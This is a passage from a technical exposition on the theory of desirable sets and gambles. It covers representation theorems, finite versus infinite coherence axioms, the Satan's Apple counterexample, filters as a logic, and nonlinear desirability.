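Every family 𝒟 that represents K is part of **D**(K), because K = K_𝒟 is a subset of K_D for every D in 𝒟. To see that **D**(K) itself represents K, take a family 𝒟 that does. The intersection of the collections K_D over all of **D**(K) is a subset of their intersection over 𝒟, which is K, since we are intersecting at least as many collections. It also includes K, because each of the collections does. ∎

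A coherent D belongs to the largest family exactly when the set of all things outside D is not in K. If that set is in K, then K is not a subset of K_D, because the set has no element in common with D. Conversely, if some set in K has no element in common with D, it lies entirely outside D, so by K2 the set of all things outside D is also in K. If we read D as a complete description of Arthur's tastes, this means that De Bock can exclude D only if he believes that Arthur likes something outside it.

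When K is the natural extension of 𝒜, de Cooman and colleagues also describe the largest family as the candidates in 𝒟_𝒜 together with all the coherent sets that include one of them. On the menu of ten pizzas, De Bock's two judgements leave 74 of the 146 coherent sets in the largest family, although two of those sets are enough to represent his beliefs.

Those two sets are minimal, meaning that neither has another member of the family as a subset. If T is finite, the minimal members always represent K, and every other representing family contains them. This can fail if T is infinite. Suppose the things are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, there are no rules, and the subject believes that all but finitely many of them are desirable, without knowing which are the exceptions. Then K consists of all infinite sets of numbers. The largest family consists of the sets that omit only finitely many numbers,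 and none of these is minimal, because removing one more number always gives another member of the family.

Candidates may be incomplete, and we cannot always replace them with maximal sets, which contain either f or −f for every nonzero gamble f. This holds even though, as we saw, every coherent set of desirable gambles is an intersection of maximal sets. If every candidate is maximal, each contains either (1, −1) or (−1, 1), so {(1, −1), (−1, 1)} is a desirable set. A subject with no opinions about a coin has not made this judgement. To represent her, we need the candidate A_des, which contains neither bet.

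### How many selections are there?

If the judgements are A₁, …, Aₙ, the number of ways to pick one thing from each is the product of their sizes:

|A₁| × |A₂| × … × |Aₙ|.

Ordinary judgements about single things do not increase the number of combinations, but each additional judgement about a pair doubles it. Twenty pairs give about a million combinations, and thirty give about a billion. Different combinations may produce the same selection, as we saw with the three pairs of propositions, but in the worst case each produces a different one.

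For gambles with finitely many states, each combination is easy to check. A candidate is an infinite cone, but one can test a set B against it without writing it down. Decadt, De Bock and de Cooman (2020), in *Inference with Choice Functions Made Practical*, give an algorithm that first checks whether B contains a gamble from A_des, in which case B is certainly desirable. If not, it takes each combination of picks u₁, …, uₙ and looks for a gamble s, either in B or equal to zero, and non-negative coefficients, not all zero, such that

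λ₁u₁ + … + λₙuₙ ≤ s in every state.

If this is possible with s = 0, the picks imply a gamble that can never gain, so we can ignore the combination. If it is possible with some s in B, the candidate contains s. If neither is possible, B is not in the natural extension and the algorithm stops. Each search is again a linear programming problem. The difficulty is the number of combinations, since confirming that B is in the natural extension requires checking all of them unless the answer comes from A_des.

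A cleverer algorithm probably could not remove this difficulty in every case, because checking consistency is at least as hard as the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. Let f₁, …, fₙ be gambles that each gain 1 in one state and lose 1 in another, with no state used twice. Let fᵢ represent the claim that statement i is true, and −fᵢ the claim that it is false. Picks from these gambles are inconsistent only if they include both fᵢ and −fᵢ for some i. A judgement such as {f₁, −f₂, f₃} then corresponds to "statement 1 is true, or statement 2 is false, or statement 3 is true". Checking whether a list of such judgements is consistent means checking whether all the corresponding "or" statements can be true at once, which is the satisfiability problem.

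One can often shrink the judgements first. Decadt and colleagues remove a gamble u from a desirable set if the set contains another gamble v such that some non-negative multiple of v pays at least as much as u in every state. If u is desirable, so is v, so u is unnecessary. With two states, this always leaves at most two gambles in each set. The idea also works for things other than gambles, and we used it earlier to reduce the two versions of the cheese pizza to the one with a cheese crust. One can also remove an entire set if it follows from the remaining judgements.

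Simplifying the sets can greatly reduce the number of combinations to check. In one of the paper's examples, a snooker expert called Roger chooses between bets on a contest with three possible results. His choices translate into eight desirable sets, and there are sixteen ways to pick one element from each. After simplification only two sets remain, {(3, −5, 0)} and {(−6, 1, 1), (−2, 2, −8)}, which leaves two combinations. The two sets are enough to reject seven of ten bets that Roger had never seen. Decadt and colleagues left it to future work to measure how the running time grows in larger problems.

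## When are finite versions of the rules enough?

Axiom K5 allows us to combine infinitely many desirable sets at once, which is a lot to ask of anyone. If K contains infinitely many pairs with no elements in common, there are more selections from them than there are natural numbers, and we have to choose a thing t_S for every one before K5 gives a conclusion. De Bock therefore asks when simpler axioms still guarantee that K has the form K_𝒟, as in the main theorem, and considers three of them:

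- K5fin. K5 holds for every finite, non-empty collection 𝒜 of sets from K.
- K5bin. Let A and B be in K. If we choose a thing from cl({a, b}) for every a in A and b in B, then the set of all the chosen things is in K.
- K5un. Let A be in K. If we choose a thing from cl({a}) for every a in A, then the set of all the chosen things is in K.

A collection K that satisfies K1 to K4 is finitely coherent if it also satisfies K5fin, 2-coherent if it satisfies K5bin, and 1-coherent if it satisfies K5un. The new axioms limit how many sets we combine, but each of those sets may still be infinite.

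Coherence implies finite coherence, which implies 2-coherence, which implies 1-coherence. De Bock points out that the step from finite coherence to 2-coherence needs some care, because K5bin lets us take A = B and pick two different things from the same set, whereas a selection contains only one pick from each set. The implication still holds because K5fin covers the cases where both picks are the same, and K2 lets us add the things chosen in the other cases.

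The pizza example shows that 1-coherence can be too weak. Let D contain margherita, meatballs, cheese, and cheese with a cheese crust. Then K_D is 1-coherent, because no single pizza in D implies a pizza outside D. But meatballs and cheese together imply meatballs with a cheese crust, which is not in D, so K_D is not 2-coherent.

### How many premises an inference needs

Whether a weaker axiom is sufficient depends on how many things cl has to consider together. De Bock distinguishes three properties:

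- cl is unitary if every inference needs only one premise, so that cl(A) is the union of the sets cl({t}) for t in A.
- cl is finitary if every inference needs only finitely many premises, so that cl(A) is the union of the sets cl(B) for finite B ⊆ A.
- cl is incremental if we can always replace all premises but one by a single consequence of theirs. Formally, if A is non-empty and t is in cl(A ∪ {a}), then some s in cl(A) satisfies t ∈ cl({s, a}).

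Every unitary operator is also finitary and incremental. One unitary operator adds to a set of gambles every gamble that pays at least as much in every state as some member of the set. Most other operators in use are not unitary.

The positive hull is not unitary, since (2, −1) and (−2, 3) add up to (0, 2), which is not a multiple of either. It is finitary because every positive combination has finitely many terms. It is also incremental, because we can add up all the terms except the one with a, and then add that one.

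The convex hull operator adds to a set all weighted averages of its elements, with positive weights that sum to 1. It has the same properties as the positive hull. The only average of a single gamble is the gamble itself, so the operator is not unitary. To show that it is incremental, we first average the gambles other than a, with their weights rescaled to sum to 1, and then average the result with a.

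For transitive closure, the things are preferences. A single preference implies only itself, so the operator is not unitary, but it is finitary because every chain of preferences is finite. De Bock also lists it as incremental, which is wrong if there are at least four options. Let A contain the preferences w over x and y over z, and let a be x over y. Together they imply w over z. But A implies only its two members, and neither of them implies w over z when combined with a alone. Both are needed because a is in the middle of the chain.

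2-coherence requires only a weaker property. We call cl pairwise if cl(D) = D for every set D that contains cl({a, b}) whenever it contains a and b. Transitive closure is pairwise, since we can build any chain by joining two preferences at a time. Every finitary and incremental operator is also pairwise, because we can handle a finite list of premises one by one.

### A representation theorem for finite sets

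Suppose we allow only finite desirable sets, and require the axioms only where they involve finite sets. If cl is finitary, combining infinitely many sets then gives nothing new. To see why, let 𝒜 consist of finite sets A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, and suppose we have chosen a t_S for every selection S. We go through the sets in order, picking one thing from each, and stop as soon as the picks so far imply one of the chosen things. Each t_S follows from finitely many picks, so we always stop. The possible sequences of picks form a tree with finitely many branches at each point and no infinite path, so the tree is finite by König's lemma. Finitely many of the sets are therefore enough, and K5fin and K2 give the same conclusion as K5. De Bock proves this for collections of any size, using Tychonoff's theorem from topology.

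The main theorem then has the following counterpart:

Let cl be finitary, and let K be a collection of finite sets of things. Then K satisfies K1 to K4 and K5fin, restricted to finite sets, if and only if there is a non-empty family 𝒟 of coherent sets of desirable things such that K consists of all the finite sets that share an element with every D in 𝒟.

K5bin can replace K5fin if cl is pairwise, and K5un can replace K5fin if cl is unitary. De Bock derives such results from the main theorem, with "finitary and incremental" in place of "pairwise". There is also a direct proof that covers all three cases.

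The "if" half holds because K_𝒟 is coherent. For the "only if" half, let B be any finite set that is not in K. We look for a coherent D that shares an element with every set in K but none with B. If such a D exists for every B, the family of all these D represents K. This family is not empty, because by K1 we can take B to be the empty set.

Consider the sets N of things that include B but do not include any set in K. B itself is one such set, by K2. Zorn's lemma, which is equivalent to the axiom of choice, gives an N of this kind that we cannot enlarge without losing this property. Let D be the set of all things outside N.

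- D shares an element with every set in K, since none of them lies inside N. By K4, D therefore contains A_des.
- D contains nothing from A_not. If N ∪ A_not included a set in K, then by K3 so would N. Since we cannot enlarge N, it already contains A_not.
- D is closed. Let a₁, …, aₙ be in D, and let t be in cl({a₁, …, aₙ}). We cannot add aᵢ to N, so there is a finite Fᵢ ⊆ N for which Fᵢ ∪ {aᵢ} is in K. We apply K5fin to these n sets. From each selection that contains something in N, we choose such a thing. The only other selection is {a₁, …, aₙ}, from which we choose t. The chosen things form a set in K, and all of them except possibly t are in N. Since N includes no set in K, t must be in D. Because cl is finitary, it follows that cl(D) = D. ∎

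If cl is pairwise, it is enough to consider n = 2, for which K5bin suffices. If cl is unitary, it is enough to consider n = 1, for which K5un suffices.

### When desirable sets may be infinite

The proof does not work for infinite desirable sets in general. If we enlarge N one thing at a time, it can end up containing all of an infinite set in K even though it did not at any earlier stage. De Bock excludes this by requiring K to be finitary, which means that a set is in K if and only if it has a finite subset in K. The finite sets in such a K determine the infinite ones, and the proof still works.

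Unitary operators need no such condition. Suppose we have chosen a t_S for every selection S from 𝒜. Each t_S follows from a single element of S. By the earlier argument for the case without an inference rule, these elements include every element of some set A in 𝒜. K5un then turns A into a desirable set of some of the t_S, and K2 adds the rest.

The table shows which axiom is sufficient, together with K1 to K4, for K to have a representation by coherent sets of desirable things.

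| Inference operator | Finite desirable sets only, or finitary K | Any K |
|---|---|---|
| Unitary | K5un | K5un |
| Pairwise, such as posi, convex hull and transitive closure | K5bin | K5 |
| Finitary | K5fin | K5 |

Requiring K to be finitary excludes some models that do have a representation. De Bock gives an example with two states, a and b, and the gambles

fₙ = (−1/n, 1), for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

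Each fₙ loses 1/n in state a and gains 1 in state b. Let Dₙ be the natural extension of {fₙ}, which consists of all nonzero gambles that pay at least as much as αfₙ in both states for some α ≥ 0. Let 𝒟 be the family of sets Dₙ. The infinite set {f₁, f₂, f₃, …} is in K_𝒟 because each Dₙ contains one of its members, fₙ.

None of its finite subsets is in K_𝒟. For fₘ to be in Dₙ, some α must satisfy −1/m ≥ −α/n and 1 ≥ α. The first condition gives α ≥ n/m, so such an α exists only if m ≥ n. So if M is the largest index in a finite subset, that subset is disjoint from D_{M+1}.

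In terms of probability, accepting fₙ means that b has probability at least 1/(n + 1). The subject is sure that this holds for some n, but will not commit to any particular n. We lose this opinion if we record only finite sets. The sets Dₙ shrink as n grows, so a finite set that shares an element with all of them must contain a gamble that belongs to all of them, and the only such gambles are those in A_des. The subject's finite desirable sets are therefore the same as those of someone with no opinions.

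### Satan's Apple

In the previous example cl was finitary but K was not, and problems can also arise when K is finitary but cl is not. De Cooman and colleagues give a counterexample suggested by Kevin Blackwell and loosely based on Satan's Apple, a puzzle by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may take as many as she likes. Each further piece seems worth taking, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden.

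In the counterexample, the things are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. We can read a positive number n as the statement "Eve takes at least n pieces" and 0 as "Eve is expelled", and call a statement desirable if it is true. Let A_des = {1} and A_not = {0}, so Eve takes at least one piece and is not expelled. The inference rule is as follows:

- If S is a finite, non-empty set of positive numbers, cl(S) = {1, …, max S}.
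- If S is infinite or contains 0, cl(S) contains every number.

This operator is not finitary, because 0 follows from all the positive numbers together but not from any finite number of them. The coherent sets of desirable things are the sets {1, …, n}.

Now let K contain every set with a positive number in it, which means every set except ∅ and {0}. K1 to K4 clearly hold. For K5fin, take finitely many sets from K and pick a positive number from each. The closure of this selection contains only positive numbers, so the thing we choose from it is positive. The set of chosen things therefore contains a positive number and is in K.

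K is therefore finitely coherent. It is also finitary, since every set in K has a single-element subset in K. But D_K, the set of things that are individually desirable according to K, contains all the positive numbers, so its closure contains 0 and D_K is not coherent. K5 fails for the same reason. The only selection from {1}, {2}, {3} and so on is the set of all positive numbers, whose closure contains 0, so K5 would require {0} to be in K. No coherent set of desirable things fits all the judgements in K, although any finite number of them are consistent.

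This kind of failure cannot happen when the operator is finitary. If t is in cl(D_K), it follows from finitely many things in D_K, and applying K5fin to their single-element sets puts {t} in K. So if K is finitely coherent, D_K is coherent.

### Should infinitely many judgements combine?

For gambles, posi is finitary, so finite coherence ensures that D_K is coherent. But it does not ensure that K has the form K_𝒟, so one still has to decide whether to adopt K5 or only its finite version. Campbell-Moore allows desirable sets to be infinite but adopts only the finite version, doubting that a person can reason from infinitely many suppositions.

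This restriction makes a further axiom necessary. Suppose that A is an infinite desirable set of gambles, and we improve each gamble g in A by adding some gamble p_g from A_des. The improved gambles should also form a desirable set. Deriving this by addition may require combining A with infinitely many single-element sets {p_g}, so Campbell-Moore adds a dominance axiom:

If A is in K and we replace each gamble in A with one that pays at least as much in every state, the new set is also in K.

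This is K5un for the unitary operator described earlier, which adds all gambles that pay at least as much as a given one. The axiom is redundant if A is finite or if we allow infinite addition. It is also redundant if there are finitely many states, because every p_g is then a positive combination of the finitely many gambles that pay 1 in one state and 0 in the others.

Applying the dominance axiom to an infinite set involves infinitely many cases, one for each gamble in A, and so does applying finite addition to infinite sets. Campbell-Moore's objection to K5 therefore has to rest on a limit to the number of judgements a person can use within a single case, rather than the number of cases she can consider.

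Campbell-Moore had already shown in *Probability Filters as a Model of Belief* (2021) that some models satisfy the finite axioms but not K5. We can construct one from the gambles fₙ. For every n, let Eₙ be the set of gambles (u, v) with nu + v > 0, which are those with a positive expectation when b has probability 1/(n + 1). Let K consist of the sets that share an element with Eₙ for all but finitely many n.

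K satisfies the finite axioms. Given finitely many sets in K, there is some n from which onwards each of them contains an element of Eₙ. If we pick one such element from each set, the positive combinations of these elements are also in Eₙ. With infinitely many sets, there may be no such n.

This K contains {f₁, f₂, f₃, …}, because fₙ₊₁ is in Eₙ. It also contains {(1, −k)} for every positive whole number k, because (1, −k) is in Eₙ whenever n > k. The subject therefore judges that at least one fₘ is desirable. But she also desires (1, −m) for every m, and

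m fₘ + (1, −m) = (−1, m) + (1, −m) = (0, 0).

Whichever fₘ she picks, it contradicts another of her judgements. K5 would put {0} in K, so K is not coherent. In terms of probability, she thinks that b has probability at least 1/(m + 1) for some m, and at most 1/(k + 1) for every k. These judgements conflict only when infinitely many of them are combined.

Campbell-Moore's axioms allow such models, and Campbell-Moore proves a representation theorem for them. Instead of a single family 𝒟, the theorem uses a collection of non-empty families of coherent sets of desirable gambles. Any two families in the collection have a common subfamily that is also in the collection. A set of gambles is desirable if it shares an element with every member of at least one family. In the example, the families are {E₁, E₂, …}, {E₂, E₃, …} and so on. Such a collection is essentially a filter, which the next section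 explains.

The finite approach has a clearer advantage when the candidates are probability distributions. *Probability Filters and Desirable Gambles* (2026) requires a subject to accept only the finite consequences of her judgements about probabilities, and uses this to answer some of Walley's criticisms of credal sets. In the earlier example, the subject thinks any gain in state a outweighs any loss in b or c, and considers c twice as probable as b. She therefore desires (ε, −1, −1) for every ε > 0, and also (0, −1, 1). No distribution gives all these gambles a positive expectation, because the gambles (ε, −1, −1) together force b and c to have probability zero, which gives (0, −1, 1) an expectation of zero. But for any finite number of these gambles, some distribution does, because we can keep c twice as probable as b and make both probabilities positive but small enough. This advantage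 largely disappears when the candidates are sets of desirable gambles, since a single coherent D can contain all the gambles she desires.

Both approaches therefore have a drawback. De Bock's axiom can rule out a set of beliefs because of a conflict that no finite argument reveals, while Campbell-Moore's axioms allow beliefs that no coherent set of desirable gambles satisfies. If desirability is a matter of fact, as with Arthur's tastes, the second drawback seems a strong reason to adopt K5, because beliefs that no possible tastes could satisfy must be wrong. The case for K5 is less clear for gambles if K is meant to describe only the commitments that a subject could work out for herself.

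The choice rarely matters in practice, because the two theories can differ only if a subject makes infinitely many judgements and at least one of them concerns an infinite set. If she makes finitely many judgements, both theories give the same natural extension, even if some of her desirable sets are infinite. This is because Campbell-Moore's rule allows her to use all her judgements at once, and she then has to check exactly the same picks as in De Bock's construction. If she makes infinitely many judgements but all her desirable sets are finite, the theories still agree, by the tree argument.

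## In what sense is reasoning about desirability a logic?

Calling a thing desirable resembles asserting a proposition. The operator cl determines which things are desirable given that others are, much as logical consequence determines which propositions follow from others. A_des corresponds to the tautologies, A_not to the contradictions, and a coherent set of desirable things to a consistent theory, where a theory is a set of propositions that contains all its own consequences.

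In the 1930s Alfred Tarski described logical consequence by an operator on sets of sentences that satisfies the same conditions, cl1 to cl3, whatever the sentences are about. Asserting a set of sentences in such a system means asserting all of them, so the system has a built-in "and". It has an "or" only if the sentences provide one, and things such as pizzas have no "or" of their own. Desirable sets add one. De Cooman and colleagues show that the result is a form of propositional logic whose propositions are about an unknown list of all the desirable things.

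### Statements as events

Take the coherent sets of desirable things as the possible answers to the question of which things are desirable. A statement about the answer excludes some of them, and those that remain form an event. For the statement that A contains a desirable thing, the event is

[A] = { D coherent : A ∩ D ≠ ∅ }.

If the subject makes several such statements, one for each set in a collection 𝒜, only the answers in the intersection of the events remain. We write this intersection as **D**(𝒜). For a coherent K, **D**(K) is the largest family that represents K, as before.

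Intersection of events corresponds to "and", and union to "or". Unions and intersections of events are again events (for example, [A] ∪ [B] = [A ∪ B]), and they obey the usual distributive laws, so the events form a distributive lattice. But there is generally no event corresponding to "not". If D belongs to an event such as [A], so does every larger coherent set, because it still contains the things D shares with A. The statement that nothing in A is desirable usually lacks this property, and then no event expresses it.

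Every collection U of coherent sets that does have this property is an event. To see this, take any coherent D outside U. Each member of U contains something outside D, since otherwise D would be larger than a member of U and would belong to U itself. So "something outside D is desirable" is true of every member of U but not of D. Combining these statements for all D outside U leaves exactly U. ∎

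This makes it easy to list all the events in a small case. Suppose the only things are the two olive pizzas, p (with pepperoni) and c (with chicken), and there are no rules. Then all four subsets of {p, c} are coherent. These four sets form sixteen collections, but only six are events.

| Coherent sets in the event | Statement | Desirable sets in the matching K |
|---|---|---|
| ∅, {p}, {c}, {p, c} | No information | None |
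| {p}, {c}, {p, c} | Arthur likes at least one | {p, c} |
| {p}, {p, c} | Arthur likes p | {p}, {p, c} |
| {c}, {p, c} | Arthur likes c | {c}, {p, c} |
| {p, c} | Arthur likes both | {p}, {c}, {p, c} |
| None | Contradiction | No coherent K |

"Arthur likes exactly one" would be the collection of {p} and {c}, which is not an event because it omits the larger set {p, c}.

If we add the rule that Arthur likes p whenever he likes c, the set {c} is no longer coherent and drops out of every row. "Arthur likes at least one" and "Arthur likes p" then become the same event, so De Bock can infer the second statement from the first. Inference rules affect the logic only by determining which sets are coherent.

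### Filters

Someone who believes certain events should also believe whatever follows from them. A filter is a non-empty collection of events that is closed under two operations:

- Weakening: if an event is in the filter, so is every event that includes it.
- Finite conjunction: if two events are in the filter, so is their intersection.

A logical theory has the same structure, since it contains the conjunction of any two of its propositions and everything that follows from them. A filter is proper if it does not contain the empty event, which stands for contradiction. A filter is principal if it contains the intersection of any infinite collection of its events. A principal filter therefore has a smallest event and consists of all the events that include it.

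With only finitely many events, every filter is principal. In the example, the filter for "Arthur likes p" contains that event, "Arthur likes at least one" and the uninformative event. Each of the five non-empty events is the smallest event of one proper filter, so there are as many proper filters as coherent models. De Cooman and colleagues prove that this is no coincidence:

- Coherent models K correspond one to one to the proper principal filters of events.
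- Finitely coherent models K correspond one to one to the proper filters of finitary events, which are the events **D**(𝒜) with 𝒜 finite.

We get K's filter by collecting the events **D**(𝒜) for all 𝒜 ⊆ K, or for all finite 𝒜 ⊆ K in the finitary case. We recover K by collecting the sets A whose event [A] is in the filter.

The axioms for K closely match the properties of a filter. K1 excludes the empty event, and K2 is a case of weakening. K3 holds because removing the things in A_not from a set leaves its event unchanged, and K4 because every coherent set contains A_des. K5 combines conjunction with weakening. If all the sets in 𝒜 are desirable, conjunction gives the event **D**(𝒜). By the earlier argument about selections, this event lies inside the event for the set of chosen things, so that set is desirable by weakening.

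The converse, that K already contains every set A whose event includes **D**(𝒜) for some 𝒜 ⊆ K, is the main step in the earlier direct proof of De Bock's theorem. The finitary case requires care with A_des. De Cooman and colleagues' operator Cl adds A_des to the premises automatically, so for gambles Campbell-Moore's dominance axiom is a special case of K5fin. With De Bock's cl, the dominance axiom may have to be assumed separately.

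Logicians would call this a soundness and completeness theorem. The axioms K1 to K5 are rules for deriving statements from one another, and the events give the statements their meaning. One can derive a statement from others exactly when it is true in every possible answer in which the others are all true. On their conference poster, de Cooman and colleagues name two inspirations from logic, Marshall Stone's representation of Boolean algebras by sets and Saul Kripke's possible worlds. Here the coherent sets of desirable things serve as the worlds.

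The two kinds of filter can differ, as in Satan's Apple. The coherent sets in that example are {1, …, n} for each positive n, and the event that Eve takes at least n pieces contains {1, …, n} and every larger coherent set. The collection of all non-empty events is a proper filter, since any finite number of them have a coherent set in common. But no coherent set belongs to all of them, so the filter is not principal, and the matching K is finitely coherent but not coherent.

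### What the filters are good for

With this correspondence, we can read K as a theory in the logician's sense about the actual but unknown list of desirable things that de Cooman and colleagues assume. Things missing from that list are not desirable, rather than merely undecided. This does not conflict with the subject's own set D, because no event depends on a thing being absent.

De Bock's representation theorem can now be proved in a few lines. If K is coherent, its filter is principal, with smallest event **D**(K). A set A is in K exactly when [A] is in the filter, which means that **D**(K) ⊆ [A], so every D in **D**(K) shares an element with A. This proof is shorter than the earlier one mostly because the hard step is now part of the correspondence. The method's main advantage is that it also covers finitely coherent models, which may have no representation of this kind.

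If K is only finitely coherent, its filter may have no smallest event, but each event in it still comes from a finite list of judgements. So A is in K exactly when some finite 𝒜 ⊆ K implies it:

K = the union, over all finite 𝒜 ⊆ K, of the intersection of the K_D for D in **D**(𝒜).

De Cooman and colleagues describe this as a limit inferior of the simple models K_D. The limit inferior of a sequence of collections contains whatever belongs to all of them from some point on. In Satan's Apple, let Dₙ be {1, …, n}. A set whose smallest positive number is m shares an element with Dₙ whenever n ≥ m. K is therefore the limit inferior of the models K_Dₙ, even though no single Dₙ shares an element with every set in K.

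None of this requires the prime filter theorem, a standard result about distributive lattices that relies on a form of the axiom of choice. A proper filter is prime if it contains at least one of any two events whose union it contains. The theorem is that every proper filter is the intersection of the prime filters that include it. For models, this means that every finitely coherent K is the intersection of the complete finitely coherent models that include it, where K′ is complete if A ∪ B ∈ K′ implies A ∈ K′ or B ∈ K′.

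This is useful for finite desirable sets. We can split a finite set in a complete model in two, keep a part that is still desirable, and repeat until one thing is left. A complete model therefore agrees with some K_D on all finite sets, and D is coherent if cl is finitary. This yields the representation theorem for finite sets from the previous section, where the proof used Zorn's lemma in place of the prime filter theorem.

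For infinite sets the splitting may never end. An example is the earlier subject who believes that all but finitely many of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on are desirable, but doesn't know the exceptions. Her K consists of all infinite sets. It is complete, because if A ∪ B is infinite, then so is A or B. But it contains no single-element set. This model is easy to describe, but de Cooman and colleagues warn that in general such models are hard or even impossible to construct. The representation by limits is more complicated, but it uses only the models K_D.

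### Filters of probability distributions

Campbell-Moore had already used filters in the 2021 paper on probability filters, with probability distributions as the possible answers. A gamble f is desirable if the filter contains the set of distributions under which f has a positive expectation. A principal filter then corresponds to a set of distributions that the subject has not excluded. Other filters can represent beliefs that no single distribution satisfies, such as those of the subject for whom any gain in state a outweighs any loss in b or c.

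Taking distributions as the possible answers makes more inferences valid. If f + g has a positive expectation, then so does at least one of f and g. With rain as the first state, (2, −1) has a positive expectation if the probability of rain is above 1/3, and (−1, 2) has one if it is below 2/3, so at least one of them always does. A subject without any opinions would then have to call {(2, −1), (−1, 2)} a desirable set. De Bock's axioms do not require this, because A_des is a coherent set that contains neither gamble.

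A condition called mixing adds the missing inferences. De Cooman and colleagues report that, with finitely many states and finite desirable sets, a model satisfies both mixing and an "Archimedean" condition exactly when it comes from some non-empty set of probability distributions. The unknown truth is then a distribution instead of a list of gambles. Whether to accept mixing depends on whether one thinks an undecided subject must be undecided between exact probabilities.

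Campbell-Moore's 2024 paper, most of which dates from 2021, replaced the distributions with coherent sets of desirable gambles, independently of de Cooman and colleagues. Its result uses filters of arbitrary families of coherent sets, and different filters of this kind can represent the same model. For example, with the two olive pizzas and no rules, fifteen non-empty families represent only five models. De Cooman and colleagues restrict the filters to events, which leaves exactly one filter for each model.

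### When the things are propositions

Suppose the things are propositions, cl is logical deduction, A_des contains the tautologies and A_not contains the contradictions. A coherent D is then a consistent theory. Desirable sets might seem superfluous here, since the subject can assert "p or q" instead of calling {p, q} a desirable set.

De Cooman and colleagues conclude that for finite sets of propositions every finitely coherent K is conjunctive, so that it has the form K_D for some theory D. This is false as it stands. Let K be the natural extension of the single judgement {p, not p}. The two candidates are the consequences of p and the consequences of not-p. The first does not contain not-p and the second does not contain p, so neither {p} nor {not p} is in K, and K is not conjunctive. The published proof takes the theory D made up of the disjunctions of all the sets in K and shows that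 any theory that fits K must include D, but it does not show that D itself fits K. In this example D does not fit K, because it contains only tautologies and neither p nor not-p is one.

The difficulty is that De Cooman and colleagues allow "desirable" to mean either "true" or "derivable". If it means "true", then for every proposition t, either t or not-t is desirable, so the subject should put {t, not-t} in K. K1 to K5 do not require this, because a consistent theory can leave t open.

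Once she has done so, a finite set is in K exactly when its disjunction is. Suppose that "p or q" is true. By K5 we can combine this with {p, not p}. When the selection contains p, we choose p, and when it contains not p, we deduce q, so {p, q} is in K. The same argument works for longer disjunctions. Conversely, each member of a set implies the disjunction of the whole set, so the disjunction is in K by K5. The single propositions in K therefore determine all its finite sets. K is still not conjunctive unless the subject has an opinion about every proposition, but the desirable sets add no information beyond her assertions.

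If "desirable" means "derivable", desirable sets can express information that a disjunction cannot. Suppose a tenant hears that her contract settles whether she may sublet her flat, but doesn't hear which way. Let p be the proposition that she may, and say that a proposition is desirable if it follows from the contract. She can then judge the set {p, not p} desirable. The disjunction "p or not p" does not express what she has learned, because it follows from every contract, including those that never mention subletting.

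## What can the things be, besides gambles on a linear utility scale?

The main objection to the theory of desirable gambles is that rule D3 lets the stakes grow without limit. If a subject accepts a bet that gains £3 or loses £1, the rule commits her to the same bet at a thousand times the stakes. If she accepts two bets, it commits her to taking both at once, even if she could afford to lose either one but not both. *Closure Operators, Classifiers and Desirability* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2023) lists budget constraints, lack of liquidity, wealth effects and risk aversion among the situations where linear utility fails. Defenders of D3 can reply by keeping the stakes small or changing the currency.

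### Small stakes and payment in chances

Suppose a subject regards a coin as fair and measures money in thousands of pounds. She counts gains at face value, but a loss of y counts as y + y². A loss of £1 then counts as 0.001001 instead of 0.001, so her utility is almost exactly linear for bets of a few pounds, but not for large bets. She accepts (3, −1), whose loss counts as 2, but declines three times that bet, (9, −3), whose loss counts as 12. The small-stakes defence is sound for small bets, but posi also adds all their multiples. We can keep the cone if calling a gamble desirable means only that she would take a small enough fraction of it.

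The other defence is to make the payoffs chances of winning a fixed prize. The running example in *Coherent and Archimedean Choice in General Banach Spaces* (De Cooman, 2020) is a coin toss that changes a subject's chance of getting the better of two rewards, and this chance serves as a linear utility scale. If one unit is one percentage point, (3, −2) raises her chance by 3 points on heads and lowers it by 2 on tails.

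If she wants a gamble f of this kind, she should also want f to go ahead on the toss of a fair coin, which amounts to ½f. Conversely, she has no reason to want ½f unless she wants f. If she wants both f and g, she should be happy to get one or the other on a coin toss, which amounts to ½(f + g), so she should want f + g too. These steps justify D3 as long as her total chance stays between 0 and 100%. They rely on mixture independence, the principle that a preference for one option over another does not change when we mix both, in the same proportion, with the same third option.

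In *Nonlinear desirability theory*, Miranda and Zaffalon object that such indirect payment looks artificial and that the scale is still linear, so a problem Maurice Allais described in 1953 remains. It involves four gambles with payoffs in millions of dollars.

| | State 1 (probability 0.89) | State 2 (0.01) | State 3 (0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| f₂ | 1 | 0 | 1.9 |
| f₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
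| f₄ | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |

People usually prefer f₁ to f₂ and f₄ to f₃. But f₁ − f₂ and f₃ − f₄ are the same gamble, (0, 1, −0.9). In the linear theory, the first preference makes this gamble desirable and the second makes its reverse desirable, so by D3 the zero gamble is in D. Converting money into utility does not help, because the two differences remain equal whatever utilities we give to 0, 1 and 1.9. We can conclude either that people make a mistake here or that the rule is too demanding.

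### Nonlinear desirability

Miranda and Zaffalon still use gambles as the things, but their gambles pay out in money, and any closure operator cl can replace posi. Their axioms are that gaining money is desirable, losing money is not, and the subject values money on a logically consistent scale. These are D1 to D3 with the usual A_des and A_not, and with this more general cl.

An ordinary utility function u is a special case, if it is increasing, invertible and zero at zero. We convert all payoffs into utilities, take the positive hull, and convert back:

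cl(A) = u⁻¹(posi(u(A))).

For the subject who counts a loss of y as y + y², the gamble (3, −1) has utilities (3, −2). Tripling these gives (9, −6), which are the utilities of the gamble (9, −2), since a loss of 2 counts as 6. She is therefore committed to (9, −2), but not to (9, −3). This is still the linear theory, with the payoffs written in a different unit.

Other operators are not based on a utility function. The simplest that Miranda and Zaffalon allow is the upward closure, denoted "up", which is the unitary operator mentioned earlier. It adds every gamble that pays at least as much in every state as some gamble already in the set.

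If the subject judges only that she finds (−1, 1) desirable, her natural extension consists of A_des and all gambles (u, v) with u ≥ −1 and v ≥ 1. This extension contains (−1, 2), but neither (−2, 2) nor (−0.5, 0.5). Her prices no longer scale with the gamble. She would pay at most 0 for (−1, 1), but would take (−2, 2) only if someone paid her at least 1, which turns it into (−1, 3).

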